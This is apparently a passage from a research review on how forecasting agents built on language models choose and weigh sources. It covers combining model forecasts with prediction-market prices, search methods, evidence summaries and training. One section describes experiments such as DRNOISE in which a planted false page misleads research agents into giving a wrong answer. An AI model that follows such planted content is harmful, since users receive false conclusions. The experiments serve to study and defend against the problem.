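An agent can be less accurate than the market and still improve on it, as the weighted averages of Alur and colleagues showed. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this happens. Let d be the model's forecast minus the existing one, and e the existing forecast minus the outcome. The best weight on the model and the resulting gain in Brier score are

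weight = −mean(d × e) / mean(d²)

gain = [mean(d × e)]² / mean(d²)

The model deserves positive weight if its forecasts tend to be above the market's when the market is too low and below them when the market is too high. The model alone forecasts better than the market only if its best weight is above one half.

Suppose the model's forecasts typically differ from the market's by 20 points, so mean(d²) is 0.04, where d is the model's forecast minus the market's. Suppose also that mean(d × e) is −0.004, where e is the market's forecast minus the outcome. The best weighted average then gives the model a weight of 0.1 and the market 0.9. The model's own Brier score is 0.032 worse than the market's, but the weighted average scores 0.0004 better than the market alone.

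Tiwari and colleagues estimated such weights from past questions, separately for each source of forecasts. Across 4,974 questions, the best of four open-weight models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, yet the weighted combination of model and existing forecasts scored 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone. The gain was clear on Manifold and close to zero on Polymarket. Among markets and forecasting crowds, the models' combined weight fell from 0.20 in the quarter with the least participation to 0.03 in the quarter with the most.

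The models could not search, so a current agent that can search may deserve more weight. The method also needs a record of past forecasts. In a later test on 1,173 questions, the gain was too uncertain to rule out no improvement.

When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast first, the potential gain from combining it with the models' forecasts fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. This supports having an agent make its own estimate before it looks at the market price.

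### When agents trade in the markets they consult

A prediction market's price is useful to an agent because it incorporates other people's information. If many of the traders are agents that read the same pages, the price partly reflects what the agent already thinks.

The number of traders then overstates the evidence. If n forecasters have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two is ρ, their average is only as good as that of

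n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. A hundred agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. Agents that also defer to the price would behave like the followers in the simulation by Smart and colleagues, who made a distortion last longer.

No one appears to have published a measurement of this feedback from language-model traders. In the average Manifold market on a personal goal, programs made about 20% of the purchases not made by the person whose goal it was, and the programs' trades moved prices an average of 1.5 points away from the outcome. Many of these programs may have been simple trading scripts.

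Other evidence is more reassuring. In *TimeSeek*, the models' errors correlated only modestly with the market's (0.19 to 0.41), so the prices did not simply duplicate the models' forecasts. Bad traders also tend to run out of money. All six models that traded on Kalshi in *Prediction Arena* lost between 16% and 31% of their capital. Better agents will keep their capital and could make prices more accurate, but another agent running on the same model would then learn less from the price.

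### Four checks before relying on a price

An agent should first check that the contract's wording matches its question, because heavy trading doesn't help if the contract is about something else. It should read the deadline, the source that will decide the outcome and any exceptions. Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI, for example, settle on rankings from Arena, a site where users vote, so they forecast a vote and not which model would suit a company. A contract that doesn't quite match can still set a limit. If the agent wants to know whether something will happen by December, the price for the same event by June gives a minimum estimate of the probability.

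The agent should check the number of traders, recent activity and the money on offer near the current price, as well as the total trading volume. No study gives a safe threshold.

Age means both how long the market has been open and how long ago the last trade took place. A market that opened an hour ago may still show its default price. If the last trade is old, the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell is a better guide than the displayed price. In the inflation market, the midpoint was 30%, while the displayed price was 28%. If important news has broken since the offers last changed, the agent has to adjust for it separately.

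The closer a question is to resolving, the more evidence the agent needs before it departs from the market price. With months to go and a price near 50%, the agent should give careful research substantial weight. With a day to go and a price of 97%, it should depart from the price only if it can name something that traders have probably missed, such as a clause in the rules or a document published minutes ago.

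## What makes agents choose and weigh sources better?

A developer could write the four checks on market prices into an agent's instructions. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether that would improve the agent's forecasts. Researchers have tested several other remedies but judged them mostly by the final score, which can improve for reasons unrelated to sources. The studies that measured how agents treat sources mostly used tasks other than forecasting.

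| Remedy | Ability it mainly addresses | Effect on forecasts tested? | Treatment of sources measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better search | Seeking | Yes | No |
| A restricted set of sources | Recognising | Yes | Partly |
| A written summary of the evidence | Weighing | Yes | No |
| A supervisor that checks disagreements | Weighing | Yes | No |
| Training an agent to search | Seeking and weighing | Yes | Only the number of searches |
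| Instructions to corroborate claims | Recognising and weighing | No | Yes |
| A separate assessment of each source | Recognising | No | No |
| A compulsory check of forecast aggregators | Seeking | No | No |

### Better search

An agent searches adaptively if it reads the results of one query before choosing the next. In fixed search, the model writes all its queries at the start and receives the results in one batch. Alur and colleagues compared the two methods on ForecastBench, with three queries for fixed search. They repeated the comparison with two commercial search providers, which they call A and B, and left out their supervising agent and final statistical correction to isolate the effect of search.

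| Brier score | Provider B | Provider A |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed search | 0.1217 | 0.1174 |
| Adaptive search | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |

The same system scored 0.1230 without any news. With adaptive search through provider A and Bridgewater's own curated news collection, it scored 0.1144 according to the paper's text, though the paper's table gives a slightly different figure.

Changing the provider improved the score by about 0.004 under either method, and searching adaptively improved it by about 0.003 with either provider. So the choice of provider mattered at least as much as letting the agent choose its queries. Fixed search through provider B was barely better than no search, which may explain why some earlier studies found search did not help forecasters.

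Alur and colleagues suspect that provider B's pages contained little relevant information, while provider A answered each query directly. If so, provider A did some of the selecting and reading for the agent. But the researchers did not rate the pages, so their results are evidence that the forecasts improved, but not that the agents chose sources better.

Search can matter far more when a model's knowledge is old. On the 64 live markets from August 2025 that closed during the study, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, much worse than answering 50% every time. The underlying model's training data ended more than a year earlier.

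An agent can also score well because its searches leak information from after the forecast date. When Alur and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on past questions, it scored 0.1076 and appeared to beat the market, but 17% of its news queries had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the benchmark. Leaks were much rarer in their main system.

The blog post *One Shot Is Not Enough*, by the builder of a bot in the Metaculus tournament, gives an example of what fixed search can miss. The question was whether the US Supreme Court would agree to hear at least ten new cases between late February and May 1, 2026. The bot found the yearly totals, calculated an average of nearly two cases a week, and gave a probability of 76.4%. The court's own lists show that it takes few cases at that time of year, and the builder thought 10 to 15% was about right. Two weeks before the deadline, the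 court had taken three cases. The bot could not have discovered the seasonal pattern because it could not follow a link from the court's website or read a PDF.

The builder then gave the bot adaptive search. Its median score relative to other forecasters rose by more than 70%, but on different questions, so the comparison is weak. The bot's ten forecasters, which all read the same research brief, also agreed more, with large disagreements on 6% of questions, down from 21%. The builder worries that the shared brief is steering them all to one answer, in which case their agreement is little evidence that the brief is right.

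Agents that read more pages also seem to gain more from search. Across the eight models Wang and colleagues tested, the number of pages read per question and the improvement from search had a rank correlation of 0.83. Kimi K3 read 6.6 pages and gained 5.8 points on the study's 100-point scale, while Claude Opus 5.5 read 0.8 pages and gained 2.4. Eight models are too few to establish that the extra reading caused the improvement, and a page count does not measure the quality of the pages.

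### Restricting what the agent can read

A developer can also limit an agent to a chosen set of sources, which excludes most of the poor ones. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this on their 287 questions. Agents searched an archive of 20.1 million English-language news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, the live web with screening, or both.

The researchers restricted the sources to prevent leaks of later information, not to improve their quality. A page saved before the forecast date can't reveal what happened afterward, but it can still contain a false claim or a worthless prediction. The researchers also screened live pages only by date, and withheld 16% of them because they appeared to contain later information.

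Compared with no search, the archive alone raised the average score by 2.7 points, the screened web alone by 3.5, and the two together by 3.4. On the 233 questions that every model answered in every condition, the web beat the archive by 0.9 points (95% interval 0.1 to 1.8). Leaks that the reviewer missed could account for some of that difference. The gains varied more by subject.

| Subject | Questions | Gain from archive | Gain from screened web | Gain from both |
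|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 77 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Economy | 65 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Technology | 27 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Health | 24 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Culture | 16 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Geopolitics | 15 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The archive lacks many pages from companies, regulators and public agencies. Wang and colleagues point out that questions on technology, health and culture often ask whether a product launch, drug approval or film release will happen as planned, and that the missing pages contain the decisive evidence. Newspapers cover interest-rate decisions and company earnings closely, so an agent limited to the archive loses less on finance and the economy. Most subjects have few questions, and the difference between web and archive was statistically significant only for health.

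On one question, the restriction did protect agents from a poor source. They had to forecast whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight, Gaganyaan G1, by September 15, 2026. No model gave a probability above 40% with the archive, but four gave between 50 and 75% with the screened web. Two of those four cited a possible launch window from social media and preferred it to a more recent statement by the programme's head that the launch would come at the end of the year or later. The agency did not launch by the deadline. When agents could search both collections, only two models stayed above 30%.

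That recovery was not typical. If agents with both collections could tell which had the better evidence on each question, their forecasts should usually be closer to the better of the two single-source forecasts. Wang and colleagues checked 1,308 cases in which a model scored differently with each collection alone and with both together. The forecast made with both collections was the best of the three in 32% of cases, in the middle in 36% and the worst in 32%, about what a third independent attempt would produce. For six of the eight models, averaging the two single-source forecasts did at least as well as giving the agent both collections, though the average had the advantage of combining two attempts.

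### Keeping a written account of the evidence

An agent that has read thirty search results may lose track of what it learned from the early ones. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster of Murphy addresses this with its running summary, which contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the question, its rules and, if there is a market, the current price.
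2. It reads everything gathered so far, updates the summary and chooses an action, such as a search or opening a page.
3. The software carries out the action and removes results from after the forecast date.
4. The results and the latest summary join the record, and the agent returns to step 2.
5. After at most ten steps, it submits a probability. Murphy averages five independent runs.

In one run, the agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It began at 50% and fell to 5% after its first search, reasoning that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% on learning that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and it stayed there seven steps later. As it prepared its answer, it combined two details it had already found, that the site's web addresses looked old and that its maps were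 fixed images someone would have to redraw. It submitted 28%, and the name did not appear in time. The other four runs missed this point, and the average forecast across all five was 57%.

Murphy measured the value of the summary by running the same agent without it. The table shows the results for market questions, converted to Brier scores.

| Model | Without the summary | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
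| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

The market price alone, which the prompts included, scored 0.034. All three models did worse than that without the summary, but the two Gemini models did better than the price with it. The summary may have helped them weigh the price against what they found, but it may also have led to better search queries, and Murphy could not separate the two effects. GPT-5.4's small loss could be due to chance. On questions about data series such as share prices, removing the summary made little difference to any of the models.

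The summary seems to retain most of what the agent needs. In a smaller test, Murphy kept only the latest search results and summary at each step. The agent then scored 2.4 points higher on the 100-point scale, though the 95% interval just includes zero.

Murphy also tried weighing each search result by formula. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the answer were Yes, and separately if it were No. With ratings y and n, the update was

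new log-odds = old log-odds + α × ln((y + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where α is below 1 because search results often repeat the same information. Suppose the current probability is 0.10, a result gets ratings of 8 and 4, and α is 0.35. The log-odds rise from −2.197 by 0.35 × ln(8.5/4.5) ≈ 0.223, which gives a probability of about 0.12.

On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier score of 0.117, which was better than the starting probabilities (0.136) but worse than the agent's own running judgement (0.088). When the rating model saw only the question and the raw search results, the best value of α was 0.05, which gives the ratings almost no weight. The ratings were more useful when the model also saw the written summary. This suggests that models judge a piece of evidence better alongside existing information than by itself.

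### Settling disagreements between runs

Alur and colleagues compared ways of combining ten runs of their agent. A plain average scored 0.1140 (lower is better). A supervising model that read all ten explanations and chose its own number did worse, at 0.1168, because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions.

The supervisor did better when it could run searches to settle the runs' disagreements. The researchers used its revised forecast only if it reported high confidence, and otherwise kept the average. This method scored 0.1125, slightly better than the plain average, but Murphy found in preliminary tests that a similar supervisor did worse than averaging. Neither study measured whether the supervisor favored the run that had read the better sources.

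### Training an agent to search

Afifi and colleagues trained their small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 past Polymarket questions. In each attempt, the model could take up to ten steps before giving a probability p. Its reward was

reward = 1 − (p − outcome)²

or one minus the Brier score. An attempt without a forecast earned 0.55, less than the 0.75 for answering 50%, so the model had a reason to finish.

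The model made eight attempts at each question. The training method, called GRPO, compares their rewards and makes the searches and reasoning in the better attempts more likely. If the event happens, an attempt with a final forecast of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.96, and one with a final forecast of 0.3 gets 0.51. Because the reward applies to the whole attempt and doesn't identify which page helped, training can also reinforce a lucky forecast that relied on a bad page.

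Training helped the model only slightly when it could not see market prices. The trained model's Brier score was only 0.002 better than Claude Opus 4.5's, at about 5% of the cost, and neither model did better than answering 50% every time. Training probably improved the score by less than 0.02, since losing the price worsened it by about 0.04, which the researchers describe as several times any gain from training.

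Other changes were larger. The gap between the model's stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.185 to 0.128 on average, and it answered almost every question instead of 79% of them. It also searched less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8, mostly because it stopped repeating queries that had returned nothing.

These improvements probably did not come from better sources. In a version with search turned off, training reduced the same calibration gap from 0.170 to 0.103, which is at least as large an improvement. Afifi and colleagues did not rate the pages the model read before and after training, though they could do so from the traces they published.

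### Telling agents to corroborate

Giving the agent an instruction is the easiest remedy to apply. Several experiments have tested whether instructions make agents less likely to believe false pages, but none measured forecast accuracy.

*DRNOISE* (2026) uses research tasks such as finding which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer, so the agent must work it out from certificates and delivery records. The experimenters then plant one page that names the wrong supplier. GPT-5.4 answered 81 of 100 tasks correctly without such a page.

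| Instruction, with the planted page present | Correct answers out of 100 | Previously correct tasks on which it gave the planted answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0 |
| Verify the evidence | 28 | 69.1 |
| Check summaries against records, version 1 | 67 | 19.8 |
| Check summaries against records, version 2 | 64 | 21.0 |

The general instruction helped a little. The specific ones helped a lot, but they described the trap, so a developer could write them only by knowing the trap in advance. A forecasting prompt could warn, for instance, that an analyst's price target is not a probability for a particular date, but it could not list every such mistake.

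Making the truth easier to find worked almost as well. When a document that stated the correct answer directly replaced one set of records, GPT-5.4 got 63 tasks right without any special instruction. A market price may help forecasting agents similarly, by giving them a probability they would otherwise have to infer.

Zhu and colleagues told research agents to treat what they found as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence supported it. They also tried a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Each measure reduced the number of reports that endorsed a false conclusion, but the two together did not eliminate them. The checking agent ran on the same model and could find the same false documents. Yet the experiment included only documents that five models with search had all judged misleading when they examined each one separately.

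The closest test to forecasting asks models for a number. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a group chat in which four people offered estimates of, for example, how many customers a company keeps. One person disagreed with the rest and described a sound method. In some versions that person's statistics were impossible, such as a margin of error dozens of times too small for the sample. The researchers measured the person's influence as

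influence = (model's estimate − others' average) / (person's estimate − others' average)

so 0 means that the model followed the others and 1 means that it followed the dissenter.

Telling models to evaluate all sources critically had no meaningful effect, but giving them a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for changed their estimates. The table shows four of the six models.

| Model | Impossible statistics: no instruction | Impossible statistics: checklist | Valid statistics: no instruction | Valid statistics: checklist |
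|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instructions made models more sceptical in general without enabling them to tell valid statistics from impossible ones, because every model that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging, since with the checklist the difference in influence between valid and impossible statistics grew in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5. But the checklist named the flaw in advance. A more realistic instruction, to check that each source's numbers were consistent, clearly widened the difference only for Opus 4.5.

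An agent that becomes suspicious of every source, including good ones, will stay closer to its starting estimate, and its forecasts will get worse whenever the new evidence is sound.

Corroboration can also fail for predictions, because forecasts can agree and all be wrong. Wang and colleagues asked models for the probability that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. Most industry forecasts were well above that figure, and the models' answers ranged from 72 to 99%. In the traces the researchers examined, models that found more pessimistic forecasts treated them as unlikely extremes. The film took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. An instruction to find a second source would have made the agents more confident, because that source would probably have agreed with the first.

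There is some direct evidence that a user's wording changes which sources an assistant cites. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compares requests written as if by a fact-checker with requests written as if by someone who already believed the claim. The wording had a small but statistically significant effect on the credibility of the cited sources, and the choice of assistant had a larger effect. The requests concerned factual claims, not forecasts.

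### Remedies without a forecasting test

*Attacks by Content* (2025) proposes that agents assess sources as a separate step. Before relying on a page, an agent would search for evidence about its publisher, and it would explain any disagreement between sources to the user. This could help with the problem in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where models identified false documents when given them one at a time but treated them as true during a long task. A forecasting agent would need the source's track record, which is often missing. The step would also add searches to every question, and no one appears to have measured whether forecasts improve enough to justify them.

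A simpler proposal is to require the agent to look for a prediction market or another forecast aggregator. Supplying a market price usually improves forecasts, but that doesn't show what telling the agent to find one would do. The agent might search badly, or accept a contract with a different deadline because it was told to find something. A fair test would give the same agent the same questions with and without the instruction, and include some questions that have no matching market.

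Such a test would need many questions to detect a change in accuracy. Suppose finding a price improves the Brier score by 0.01, as it did for Alur and colleagues' searching agent, and the instruction leads the agent to a price it would otherwise have missed on half of the questions. The average gain is then 0.005. If the difference between the two forecasts' scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, making the gain twice its standard error takes

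(2 × 0.1 / 0.005)² = 1,600

questions. A few dozen traces could be enough to show whether the agent opened market pages more often.
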